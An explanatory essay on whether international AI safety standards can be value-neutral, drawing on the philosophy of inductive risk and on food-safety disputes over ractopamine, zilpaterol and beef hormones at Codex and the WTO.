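# Can international AI safety standards claim scientific neutrality across differing value systems?

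## What scientific neutrality would mean for a safety standard

An AI safety standard is an agreed document that sets out how developers should test an AI system, how they should manage its risks or how much risk they should tolerate. Governments, AI companies and standards bodies are writing such documents for use across borders. They often present the work as technical and say that countries can share it even where they disagree about free speech, religion or the proper reach of the state. People in other fields, above all food safety, have long argued about whether a common standard can be neutral in that way, and they still disagree.

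The question is pressing for AI because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both want international standards. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) noted that a US executive order made leadership on international technical standards a priority, and that a 2018 Chinese government white paper called for universal principles and standards for AI safety. Since then, national AI institutes have begun to test models together, and in February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI.

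If a safety standard follows from evidence alone, a government that rejects it is rejecting evidence. But a standard may also contain value judgements about what matters or how much, which evidence alone cannot settle. A government can then accept every finding behind the standard and still have reasonable grounds to reject it.

### What a standard is and how it gains force

A standard sets out rules, methods or limits for repeated use, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. Standards bodies are organisations that write standards through a formal procedure. The main ones in AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on information technology, and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. The equivalent in food is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, or Codex, which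 the UN's food and health agencies founded.

Some standards specify a product's dimensions, test methods or minimum performance. Others describe how a company should manage a task, such as finding and fixing security weaknesses. A product standard often has to state a number, while a management standard can let each company choose its own. Demortain (2010), in *The Many Meanings of ‘Standard’*, argues that abstract rules like those in management standards spread easily because they leave so much to the people who use them.

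Experts do most of the drafting. According to Cihon, international bodies generally expect anyone who wants to change a draft to give technical reasons, and they aim for consensus, which need not be unanimous. Cihon notes in a footnote that technical reasoning can support several versions of the same standard, each with different winners and losers.

A value judgement in a voluntary standard may end up governing people who had no say in drafting it, because the standard can become hard to avoid once other institutions adopt it. Legislators cite standards in regulations. The US Department of Defense includes them in its requests for proposals and contracts, and judges contractors against them. Large companies demand compliance from suppliers, and compliance can also protect a firm in a lawsuit or lower its insurance premiums. Treaties put pressure on governments too. The World Trade Organization's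 TBT Agreement, which covers technical regulations and standards for goods, directs members to use suitable international standards where they exist, and its SPS Agreement requires food, animal and plant health measures to be based on science. Voluntary standards can spread widely. By 2017, organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for the environmental management standard ISO 14001, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility.

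### Assessing a risk and deciding about it

The usual defence of neutrality separates risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk management means deciding what to do about the assessed risk, including whether to accept it. On this view, scientists assess risks, while public authorities manage them and make the value judgments. Trade law relies on a related idea, the level of protection, which is the amount of risk a country chooses to accept. The treaties let each country set that level but call for its protective measures to have a scientific basis.

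This division took its familiar form in the United States. After disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances, Congress asked for a study of how federal agencies assess health risks. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators call the Red Book. It divided risk assessment into four steps, which the National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* later restated. Assessors establish whether an agent can cause the harm (hazard identification), how the harm grows with the dose (dose-response assessment), and who receives how much (exposure assessment). They then combine the answers into an estimate of the risk (risk characterisation). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built these principles into its practice.

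The Red Book did not treat risk assessment and risk management as cleanly separable. On Demortain's reading, its main recommendation was that agencies should distinguish the two conceptually without separating them organisationally. A National Research Council official who had worked on the report told Demortain that risk assessments are "inherently overlays of scientific and political factors". The letter accompanying the report attributed the basic problem to incomplete data, which no reorganisation would fix. Many governments separated the two organisationally anyway. The SPS Agreement and then a Codex guideline adopted the four-step procedure. Under the guideline, governments should keep assessment and management functionally separate "to the degree practicable".

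A food microbiologist from New Zealand's food authority, writing for Codex in 1993, complained that risk analysts had so few rules that different groups of experts could reach different assessments from essentially the same data. Common rules reduce that problem and give outsiders something to check, which is a serious argument for a fixed procedure. But somebody has to write the rules and pick the assumptions that fill the gaps, so part of the judgement moves from the person who applies the procedure to the person who drafts it. Two laboratories can follow the same instructions and get the same answer because both rely on the drafter's value judgement.

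### Where value judgements enter

Research on dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, is an example of this. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, followed the evidence from the laboratory to regulation. The first choice is which harms to count. For dioxins, regulators concentrated on cancer, partly because toxicologists through the 1970s and most of the 1980s believed that it would appear at lower doses than any other effect. An AI standard also needs a list of harms. The list might include help with weapons, unfair treatment of applicants, damage to public order or insults to religion, and no experiment can determine which of these belong on it.

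The next step, measurement, can also leave room for judgement. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats that had received dioxin. Pathologists examined the female rats' liver slides at least three times: for the original study, for the EPA in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. The tumour counts differed even though the slides were the same. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed on how to classify what they saw, so they voted. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after that reading. Toxicologists had revised the classification scheme in the meantime, so the different counts do not prove that anybody's values influenced them, but the vote does show that trained readers had room for judgement. Pathologists who classify more doubtful growths as malignant will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms.

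The data also have gaps. The Dow study used about 50 female rats at each dose, and the lowest dose produced no significant increase in tumours. This could mean that dioxin has a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm, or that the harm continues at a rate too low to detect with 50 rats. In the second case, regulators should extend the curve down towards zero. Douglas points out that a study of that size cannot detect an extra cancer in one animal out of a hundred. A larger study would help, but a two-year experiment on 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

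The same arithmetic applies to AI tests. If a model fails on a dangerous task one time in a hundred, and the runs are independent, the chance that a tester sees no failure in 50 runs is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. Whoever writes the standard then has to decide what a clean result means, because the test data do not determine it.

The last two choices, where to set the limit and who carries the burden of proof, are the most visible. Douglas describes how US agencies accepted a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million from chemicals that damage DNA, a figure that the biology of cancer does not determine. Uncertainty favours the producer when a product can stay on the market until a critic proves harm, and works against the producer when it must prove safety first. Precaution is the policy of restricting something before its harm is established, because waiting for proof could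 allow serious harm.

### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that values enter science itself, not only the choice of topic and the choice of policy. He reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical matter. We would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

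Rudner tied the point to ordinary statistics. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a one-in-twenty risk of declaring an effect where none exists. With the same data, a stricter level means fewer false alarms but more missed effects. The textbook Rudner quoted said the usual levels had become customary "without any rigid theoretical justification".

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk. It is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and its importance depends on how serious the consequences of each error would be. Douglas extended the idea from the final conclusion to the earlier steps of research, since a scientist can also be wrong in choosing a method, reading a slide or adopting a background assumption, and so scientists have already taken many of these risks by the time a regulator sees the result.

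The argument lets values help decide how much evidence to demand, but it doesn't let people believe whatever they would like to be true. Hempel held that a value judgement can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it. Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, rejects the ideal of value-free science but also insists that values must not dictate beliefs. On both views, a laboratory is wrong to hide a bad test result because a government dislikes it.

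### What the cost of error does to a limit

A small calculation makes the point exact. A regulator has to permit or restrict a product, and the evidence gives a probability p that the product is harmful. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is restricting a harmless product, and M the cost of a missed harm, which is permitting a harmful one. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of permitting is then pM, and the expected cost of restricting is (1 − p)F. A regulator who wants the lower expected cost restricts when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

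p > t, where t = F/(F + M).

Now let two regulators read the same report and agree that p is 5 per cent.

| How the regulator values a missed harm | Threshold t | Expected cost of permitting | Expected cost of restricting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 10F | about 9% | 0.5F | 0.95F | Permit |
| M = 100F | about 1% | 5F | 0.95F | Restrict |

Neither regulator has made a scientific mistake. At a probability of 5 per cent, restriction is justified only if a missed harm is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one regulator puts the ratio above 19 while the other puts it below. More research may end the dispute, since both would restrict if better evidence raised p to 20 per cent and both would permit if it lowered p below half a per cent. But if p is between about 1 and 9 per cent, they can agree on every fact and still want different standards.

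Even the formula involves a choice, because it assumes that the regulator should minimise expected loss. For cases where nobody can justify a probability, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed instead choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, both regulators would restrict the product, because both think a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought the rule far too pessimistic for general use, but accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right and that nobody had a good account of when.

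### Would probabilities or hedges keep the values out?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, mainly disputed Rudner's first premise. He argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should report probabilities and let other people act on them. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor may want to inject a child with it, and a vet may want to inject a pet monkey. The doctor needs more assurance than the vet, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve one of them badly, whereas both can use the same probability.

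Rudner had anticipated this. He said that to report that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that the objection was weighty and that his own view required a theory of probability nobody yet had. Douglas's example of the rat livers raises a practical difficulty, because a probability calculated from tumour counts already depends on someone's decisions about the doubtful slides.

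Even if Jeffrey is right, his proposal suits the report that comes before a standard. In the example above, the assessors need only give both regulators the figure of 5 per cent. A standard that contains a limit must go further, because it prescribes action, which Jeffrey says depends on values as well as probabilities. His argument also counts against a single worldwide limit, because countries that weigh errors differently are in the position of the doctor and the vet, and one limit would make the same decision for all of them.

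In 2013, the philosopher Gregor Betz offered a second way for scientists to avoid value judgements. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* (Ward and Creel, 2024) says he advises them to weaken each claim until no reasonable doubt remains. They can give a range instead of a figure, say that something is possible instead of likely, or state the assumption a result depends on. Once a claim is about as certain as "coal burns", the risk of error no longer matters in practice, so scientists need no value judgement to manage it. Betz wants this because he believes that in a democracy, elected authorities should choose society's goals and experts should only advise on how to reach them.

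Ward and Creel doubt that the method leaves scientists enough to say. Very few useful claims about climate, vaccines or child development are as certain as "coal burns". A forecast that average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century may be safe from error, but no government could plan with it. Ward and Creel also report the philosopher Daniel Steel's objection that scientists can be uncertain even about what is possible.

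The objection is strong against Betz's ideal of near certainty but weaker against hedging in general. If the assessors say only that p lies between 2 and 8 per cent, each of the two regulators still knows what to do, because the whole range lies below one regulator's threshold and above the other's. They still disagree, but the range makes it clearer why. A range from zero to 50 per cent would help neither of them.

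A standard can borrow the method up to a point. It can describe the uncertainty in the evidence in an annex, or list several limits and state the assumption about the consequences of error behind each. A management standard can let each user set the limit. These options reduce the value judgements that the drafters impose on others, but they also give up some of the uniformity that made an international standard attractive. Once a standard sets the level at which a product passes or fails, someone has chosen how to weigh the two errors.

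### Three senses of neutrality

People who call a standard neutral may mean quite different things, and the arguments above do not touch them all equally.

In the most demanding sense, a standard is neutral if nothing in it depends on a judgement about what matters. This resembles what the philosopher Hugh Lacey calls impartiality, which Douglas summarises as the idea that social and ethical values play no part in weighing evidence, but here the requirement covers the whole standard. Parts of a standard may come close. A formula for calculating an error rate is the same in Beijing and Brussels, but choosing which error to measure and what limit to set on it depends on judgements about what matters. If the argument from inductive risk is sound, a complete safety standard cannot be neutral in this sense.

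A standard can also be neutral by stating its value choices, such as which harms matter and how to weigh errors, and reporting as fact which limit follows from them. Rudner's conclusion was close to this. He proposed that objectivity lies at least partly in being precise about which value judgements an inquiry makes and might have made. The test is whether a reader with other values could change the inputs and work out a different limit. Standards will usually pass this test only partly. Ward and Creel cite the philosopher Rune Nyrup's point that values influence countless small choices, many of them invisible even to the scientists who make them.

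The remaining sense is procedural. A standard is neutral in this sense if the people and countries it affects had a fair say in writing it, under rules that did not favour one side's values. The preface to the Red Book claims roughly this about the committee's own work. It calls the committee's judgements "necessarily subjective" but says that the members tried to be impartial, and it points to their range of backgrounds. Ward and Creel add a further condition, that a scientific claim can help to justify a public policy only if it meets standards of evaluation that the public shares. They think hedging is often worthwhile because it helps claims meet those standards. They are writing about citizens of one state. The condition is harder to meet between states, because governments may disagree about what counts as good evidence as well as about what to do with it.

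A standard can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. A committee could include every country and vote fairly, yet publish a limit without explaining the values behind it. A single company could explain its value choices carefully without consulting anyone. Neutrality in the second sense is especially limited in use when one limit applies to the whole world. A country that weighs errors differently can follow the reasoning and work out its own limit, but this helps little unless the standard, or the trade law behind it, allows the country to use that limit.

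## The Codex Alimentarius votes on growth drugs in meat

Codex members have adopted limits for growth drugs in meat by majority vote three times: for hormones in 1995, ractopamine in 2012 and zilpaterol in 2023. Farmers give these drugs to healthy animals to make them grow faster or leaner. Before each vote, an independent expert committee had judged the proposed limits safe, but a large share of governments still voted against them. The ractopamine dispute is especially well documented because the experts published their calculations and their critics responded to them line by line.

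### How Codex makes a standard

Codex exists to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual* (2014). Its members split the work between assessment and management. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent scientists convened by the UN's food agency (FAO) and health agency (WHO), assesses animal drugs. JECFA estimates how much of a drug a person can safely eat every day and recommends a maximum residue limit for each kind of tissue. Government delegates discuss those limits in a specialised committee. The full Commission, which any member country of FAO or WHO can join, then decides whether to adopt them. A draft moves through eight steps, with a first adoption at Step 5 and final adoption at Step 8.

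Delegates normally adopt standards by consensus. If they cannot agree, they can adopt a standard by a simple majority of the votes cast. The European Union may vote on behalf of its members, casting one vote for each member state present.

Before 1995 a government could ignore a Codex standard with little consequence. The SPS Agreement came into force that year and named Codex as its benchmark for food safety. A country that follows a Codex standard can now presume that it complies with the treaty, while a country that wants stricter protection needs a scientific justification. Norway's food safety authority, Mattilsynet, writes in *Vedtatte standarder på CAC46* (2023) that countries that build their rules on Codex standards meet the requirement for a scientific basis.

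In 1991 the Commission voted against limits for growth hormones in beef. In July 1995, a few months after the treaty took effect, it adopted limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. Abstentions do not count, so 33 votes were enough, although they came from fewer than half of the 69 participating delegations. The European Community banned the hormones, while the United States wanted to export beef produced with them. The two were soon in litigation at the World Trade Organization.

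### The Statements of Principle

In the same year, the Commission tried to settle what such decisions could be based on. Its *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science* require standards to rest on "sound scientific analysis and evidence", but say that Codex will also consider, where appropriate, "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade. The phrase does not specify which factors are legitimate, and the members did not agree on criteria until 2001.

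Under those criteria, delegates may bring in other factors when they manage a risk, but not when experts assess it. Delegates should document each factor and explain why they included it. They may consider whether a measure is feasible, especially in developing countries, but must support economic concerns with quantifiable data. Because some legitimate concerns of governments do not apply worldwide, the criteria also state that Codex should consider only factors "which can be accepted on a worldwide basis", or regionally for a regional standard.

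Under that last criterion, if voters in one country object to giving healthy animals drugs merely to make the meat leaner, their government may act on the objection at home, but it does not count at Codex because other countries do not share it. The rule has a good reason, because without it any government could cite a local preference, or protection for its own farmers, as a ground for blocking everyone else. But the decision still involves values. The rule makes consumer health almost the only ground for refusing a limit, and the members chose to rank health above the other reasons people care how farmers produce meat.

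The Statements also allow members who agree on the necessary level of protection for public health, but differ about "other considerations", to abstain from accepting a standard without necessarily preventing Codex from adopting it. This provision is meant to let countries with different values share one document, but it depends on their agreeing about health, and in the case of ractopamine they disputed that too.

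### How six men produced an intake limit

Ractopamine is a beta-agonist, a drug that stimulates some of the same receptors as adrenaline. Doctors use other beta-agonists to treat asthma. Farmers mix ractopamine into the feed of pigs and cattle in the last weeks before slaughter. The main worry for people who eat the meat is the drug's effect on the heart, which it makes beat faster and pump more blood.

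When JECFA first reviewed ractopamine, it could not set an acceptable daily intake because it could not identify a dose that had no effect on the heart. It tried again in 2004 with more data. Ungemach's *Ractopamine (addendum)*, the report on that evaluation, describes the study on which the result depended. Researchers gave six healthy men a placebo and then single doses of 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 milligrams, at least 48 hours apart, and took 14 measurements of the heart and circulation at hourly intervals. The men's heart rates rose by about 20 beats a minute at 15 milligrams and about 50 at 40 milligrams. One man left the study after the 25-milligram dose because of its effects on his heart. The researchers saw only minor changes at 10 milligrams and apparently none at 5.

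JECFA took 5 milligrams as the dose without effect. The men weighed about 75 kilograms on average, so the dose came to 67 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight. The committee divided this by 10 to allow for differences between people, and by a further 5 to protect sensitive individuals and to allow for the small number of volunteers:

67 ÷ (10 × 5) = 1.34, which JECFA rounded to 1 microgram per kilogram per day.

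A person weighing 60 kilograms may therefore take in up to 60 micrograms a day. To set limits for meat, JECFA assumed that a person eats 300 grams of muscle, 100 of liver, 50 of kidney and 50 of fat every day. It recommended limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram for muscle and fat, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney. Someone who ate that diet with all the meat at these limits would take in 12 micrograms of ractopamine itself. JECFA also counted the substances that the animal converts the drug into, which brought the total to about 50 micrograms, or 84 per cent of the permitted intake.

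The heart rates, body weights and residues in the meat were measured, but the committee chose the factor of 50. Toxicologists conventionally allow a factor of 10 for differences between people. Ungemach gives no calculation for the additional factor of 5, only that the committee considered it appropriate. Rounding 1.34 down to 1 made the limit a quarter stricter. The assumed diet is also a convention, and it deliberately overestimates what most people eat, since few eat liver and kidney daily.

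The choice of test subjects mattered more than any of these. Dogs reacted to ractopamine at far lower doses than monkeys, and JECFA concluded that monkeys were the better guide to people. The US Food and Drug Administration had already set a limit of 1.25 micrograms in 1999. *Managing meat exports considering production technology challenges* traces that limit to a no-effect level of 125 micrograms per kilogram, the same level JECFA found in monkeys. The table compares those two results with two other figures from the same evidence, to which it applies the same divisors for illustration.

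| Starting point | No-effect level (micrograms per kg) | Divisor | Daily limit (micrograms per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six men, lowest dose (JECFA's choice) | 67 | 50 | 1.34, rounded to 1 |
| The same men, lower end of the statistical range for one heart measurement | 35 | 50 | 0.7 |
| Monkeys (the US regulator's figure) | 125 | 100 | 1.25 |
| Dogs, single dose | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |

Three of the four results are close together, which supports JECFA. The dog study would have produced a limit fifty times lower. Whether a dog or a monkey better predicts how a human heart will respond is a scientific question, but scientists had to answer it on thin evidence. A wrong answer would harm either consumers, by setting the limit too high, or producers, by setting it too low.

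### The European objection

The European Union banned beta-agonists for growth promotion in 1996, before anyone there had assessed ractopamine. In 2007 its delegates told the Codex committee on animal drugs that they could not support the limits because EU law did not allow such uses. The committee noted that this was not a scientific argument and sent the limits on for adoption. The European Commission then asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to review JECFA's work, and in particular to look for information that might cast doubt on its scientific basis.

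A US government paper, American Institute in Taiwan's *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012), accuses the EU of trying to find a scientific rationale for a position it already held. The sequence of events makes the accusation plausible, and the Codex rules encourage such behaviour, since a government whose real objection does not count has reason to find one that does. But the motive for commissioning a review does not show that the reviewers were wrong.

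Their main criticism, in EFSA's *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009), is a strong one: the researchers had designed the study of six men as a pilot to choose doses for a larger trial, not to establish a dose without effect. The panel calculated that if ractopamine changed the heart's output by 10 per cent, a study of this size had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance. Reaching the customary 80 per cent chance would have taken about 60 people. The dioxin study of 50 rats had the same problem. The reviewers and JECFA even disagreed about whether the volunteers knew what they were taking. JECFA called the trial single-blind, meaning that they did not, while EFSA called it open-label, meaning that they did.

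The panel then looked at each man separately. Systolic blood pressure rose more after the 5-milligram dose than after the placebo in four of the six men, and diastolic pressure did in five. The panel acknowledged that chance could explain these differences, but it would not accept 5 milligrams as a dose without effect. It also thought JECFA's factor of 50 did not sufficiently protect children, people with certain genetic variants, and the 10 to 15 per cent of the population with cardiovascular disease.

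The panel refused to apply a larger factor, an obvious remedy, because with so many uncertainties "more or less arbitrary estimations prevail". It proposed no intake limit. In practice this left the European ban in place, so the refusal had consequences, as setting a limit would have. The panel also made a value judgement in defining harm, since it wanted the limit to prevent brief "subjective discomfort" as well as medically significant effects.

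Despite the political dispute, EFSA and JECFA both thought ractopamine unlikely to cause cancer in consumers, and EFSA's panel said it would arrive at similar residue limits for pigs if it accepted JECFA's intake limit. JECFA's secretariat answered the central criticism by saying that EFSA had reviewed an existing assessment without new data, and that JECFA had weighed all the relevant studies, including those in monkeys, which supported the same limit. EFSA's counterargument was that animals given a beta-agonist for weeks can become less sensitive to it, so long studies in monkeys may be a poor guide to the effect on a person who eats one contaminated meal.

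More data could have narrowed this disagreement. Without them, each side had to decide whether six men, some monkeys and a factor of 50 were enough, which is a case of inductive risk. A government that sees ractopamine as a useful way to produce affordable meat may reasonably find the evidence sufficient, while one that sees no worthwhile benefit can just as reasonably ask for the trial with 60 people.

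### China's pigs and the assumed diet

China raised a different problem in 2009. Its delegates pointed out that lung, stomach, heart and intestines are important foods for many consumers in Asia, but JECFA had set limits only for muscle, liver, kidney and fat. The Chinese government supplied three studies, from laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing, in which researchers fed ractopamine to different breeds of pig for 30 days and measured how much remained in each organ. In the Wuhan study, lungs contained more of the drug than liver or kidney, and the researchers could still detect it nine days after the last dose.

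JECFA reviewed the studies in an electronic meeting, and FAO (2010) published the result. The reviewers simulated 80 years of daily meals using data from the Wuhan pigs, which had the highest residues in muscle, liver and kidney. They then changed the simulated diet and counted the days on which a person would exceed the acceptable intake.

| Daily diet in the simulation | Share of days above the acceptable intake |
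|---|---|
| JECFA's standard diet | 1.2 to 1.8% |
| 250 g of liver in place of the usual liver and kidney | 8.3 to 8.8% |
| 200 g of kidney in place of the usual liver and kidney | 50.6 to 51.7% |

With 300 grams of lung instead of liver and kidney, the estimated daily intake itself was above the limit in two of the three Chinese studies. These tests are severe, since hardly anyone eats 200 grams of kidney every day for 80 years. Slightly exceeding the acceptable intake for a day also doesn't make someone ill, because the limit includes a safety factor. The amount of liver, however, was based on a Chinese national survey of what people eat.

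JECFA concluded that its limits were still sound for the four tissues they covered, with average intake at about half the permitted amount. For lung, it said that governments might need to consider specific measures, and noted that there was no agreed international figure for how much lung people eat. China's objection therefore partly succeeded on scientific grounds. It also exposed a weakness that the disputes over values had not raised. Two countries can accept the same drug, the same toxicology and the same level of protection, and still need different limits because their people eat different parts of the pig. In Taiwan, by contrast, *Dietary Exposure and Risk Assessment of Beta-Agonist Residues* found no present concern from imported beef. Even children who ate a great deal of it would need to eat at least seven times as much before the intake became worrying.

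### The vote of July 2012

By 2012 the limits had been waiting at the final step for two years. Their supporters argued that JECFA had reviewed them three times, that many countries based national law on Codex limits, and that further delay for non-scientific reasons would undermine risk assessment in general. The United States added that no government would have to permit ractopamine on its own farms, and that a limit would only let importing countries accept meat with confidence. In its paper, the United States also objected that the EU had banned a class of about 40 substances because some farmers were using some of them illegally, although nobody had shown that every one was unsafe under all conditions.

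The EU objected that safety questions remained, and it also opposed using drugs only to promote growth, with no benefit to the animal's health. Only the first objection fitted the Codex criteria. China continued to press its concern about drug residues in lung.

USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that in Rome, after a round of speeches in which nobody changed position, Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. The delegates voted 92 to 41 for secrecy, then 68 to 64 to go ahead with a decision, and finally 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. Seven abstained, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). As with the hormones, fewer than half of the participating delegations voted in favour, and if one supporter had changed sides, the result would have been a tie. Because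 the ballot was secret, nobody can tell from the count which governments voted for the limits.

WHO told the public that the vote followed a rigorous scientific assessment showing that the permitted residues would have no impact on human health. It did not mention EFSA's review. The US delegates were pleased with the result but uneasy about the method, and said voting should remain a rare exception to consensus. The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations.

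The vote did not open the closed markets. The EU kept its ban, which covers imported meat as well as European production, according to EFSA. China and Russia also continued to refuse meat from animals treated with ractopamine.

### Zilpaterol, and agreement on the science

The same session also considered zilpaterol, another beta-agonist, which farmers give to cattle. The EU and others opposed a JECFA assessment, arguing that it would waste time and money because they would block consensus on any limit. The United States replied that it was wrong to judge a substance before the experts had examined it. FAO's legal counsel cited the need for predictable procedures, and the Commission put zilpaterol on JECFA's list for assessment.

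The assessment did not end the dispute. In 2019 the Executive Committee created a sub-committee to work out how chairs and delegates should apply the Statements of Principle (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2019), but the committee on animal drugs still could not agree on zilpaterol. In 2022 the chairperson proposed a special procedure that would let the Commission move the limits to the final step in one session. A simple majority can adopt a disputed limit, but this change to the rules needed two-thirds (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2022). The members voted to advance the limits to Step 5 but refused to change the rules (University of Reading, 2022).

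The Commission held the final votes in November 2023, and Leprêtre (2024) describes them in detail. The chairperson first asked members about JECFA's assessment, separately from what the Commission should do, and almost all of them accepted it as robust. Thailand and some others agreed with the work but repeated China's earlier point that JECFA had examined too few of the tissues people in their countries eat. Members disagreed when the chairperson then asked what the Commission should do. They voted 86 to 51 to advance the limits to Step 8 and 88 to 49 to adopt them, with 11 abstentions each time. The limits are 0.5 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 3.3 in kidney and 3.5 in liver.

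Some developing countries that did not permit zilpaterol still wanted a Codex limit so that they could check imported meat. The United Arab Emirates, which prohibited growth promoters in meat production and intended to ban imports of meat produced with them, cited its rights under the SPS Agreement. The United Kingdom, with support from China and others, proposed a footnote saying that trade in zilpaterol-treated meat should require agreement between the countries concerned. Opponents answered that Codex standards were voluntary anyway and that a footnote would create second-class standards. The members adopted the limits without the footnote.

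The same session also paused work on the guidance for applying the Statements of Principle until the chairs of Codex bodies had more experience with it. By then, the guidance included a decision tree. Members still use reservations to register dissent. Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* reports that the Commission adopted further limits for animal drugs at its July 2026 session, while some members recorded reservations.

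### Did science win, or did a majority?

Supporters of the limits can say that science prevailed over politics. Independent experts examined the evidence, re-examined it when China and the EU objected, and published their reasoning in enough detail for others to criticize it. A large group of governments wanted to set the result aside for reasons that the rules excluded, but the majority outvoted them. This matters most to countries that cannot afford their own toxicologists, because they would lose advice they cannot replace if a powerful importer could veto any assessment whose consequences it disliked.

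But a vote cannot establish that ractopamine is safe. If two delegations had voted differently in 2012, the limits would have failed, but the six men's heart rates would have been the same. The delegates decided whether the evidence was good enough and whether anything besides health should count, and governments with different priorities answered those questions differently.

The zilpaterol vote supports this second reading more clearly than the ractopamine vote does. In 2012 the two sides also disagreed about the evidence, and EFSA's doubts about the human study were serious, so members could have voted against the limits because they wanted better science. In 2023 the members had accepted the assessment almost unanimously before 49 of them voted no, so more toxicology would be unlikely to have changed their minds. The majority was within its rights under the Codex procedure, but its decision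 was risk management, and calling it a scientific result hides what the members disagreed about.

The Statements of Principle invite members to abstain when they agree about health but differ about other things, and several supporters of the limits urged those 49 to do so. The SPS Agreement gave them a reason to refuse. Abstaining does a country no harm within Codex, but once the standard exists, an exporter can cite it as the international benchmark and ask for the scientific justification behind a stricter rule, which a government whose objection is to the drug's purpose cannot provide.

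## The beef hormone dispute at the World Trade Organization

The first dispute that the World Trade Organization (WTO) decided under the SPS Agreement was about growth hormones in beef. The EU, which WTO documents then called the European Communities, banned six hormones for fattening cattle and refused meat from treated animals. The United States and Canada challenged the ban in 1996, the year after the Codex vote on hormones. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from the WTO's panels, ruled on the dispute twice, in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) and *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008). Both times, its judges had to decide how far a government may follow its own values on food safety and what it must support with science.

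### What the SPS Agreement asks of a government

Each country chooses its own level of protection and need not express it as a number, but the Appellate Body held that the level must be clear enough for a panel to apply the treaty. Article 5.1 requires a government to base the measure it uses to achieve that level on a risk assessment. For food, this means evaluating the "potential for adverse effects" on health from an additive, contaminant, toxin or disease-causing organism. A government that wants no added risk from a drug may therefore ban it, but only if an assessment supports the view that the drug could do harm. The government may rely on an assessment carried out by another country or an international body.

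Article 5.7 allows a government with too little evidence for a risk assessment to act provisionally on the information it has, provided that it looks for more and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. Article 5.5 prohibits a country from protecting its people strictly in one case and loosely in a comparable one if the difference is arbitrary and results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

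A country that adopts a Codex standard avoids most of this work. Bevilacqua, in *Global food safety regulation and the interplay between global standards and WTO*, argues that this makes voluntary standards almost binding, since a government will struggle to justify a stricter rule where a science-based standard already exists. The Appellate Body eased the burden in one respect. The hormone panel had required the EU to prove its ban was lawful, but the Appellate Body held that the complaining countries must first make a plausible case against a measure, even one that departs from an international standard.

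### Why the European ban failed

Three of the hormones occur naturally in people and cattle (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone), and three are synthetic (trenbolone, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). The EU gave the panel a good deal of scientific evidence, including a 1982 report by its own scientific committees and JECFA's assessments of 1988 and 1989. These studies did not help its case because, by the panel's account, they had found the five hormones they covered (all but MGA) safe for growth promotion if users followed good veterinary practice.

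The EU relied more on 1987 monographs in which the International Agency for Research on Cancer had reviewed evidence that such hormones can cause cancer. The Appellate Body accepted that the monographs pointed to a general risk of cancer. But the agency had not examined the residues left in meat from treated cattle, so the Appellate Body did not find the monographs "sufficiently specific to the case at hand".

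One expert consulted by the panel, George Lucier, did estimate the risk from eating treated meat. He estimated that about 110,000 of every million women in North America and Europe would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle given oestrogens as directed. In a footnote, the judges applied that rate to the EU's 371 million inhabitants and calculated that up to 371 might get cancer, though about half that number would be closer because Lucier's estimate was for women only. The treaty left the EU free to refuse even a risk that small, and the judges held that a country need not show that a risk exceeds any minimum size. But they set the estimate aside because Lucier had not based it on research into residues in treated meat, and they thought one such opinion could not outweigh the studies that had looked at residues.

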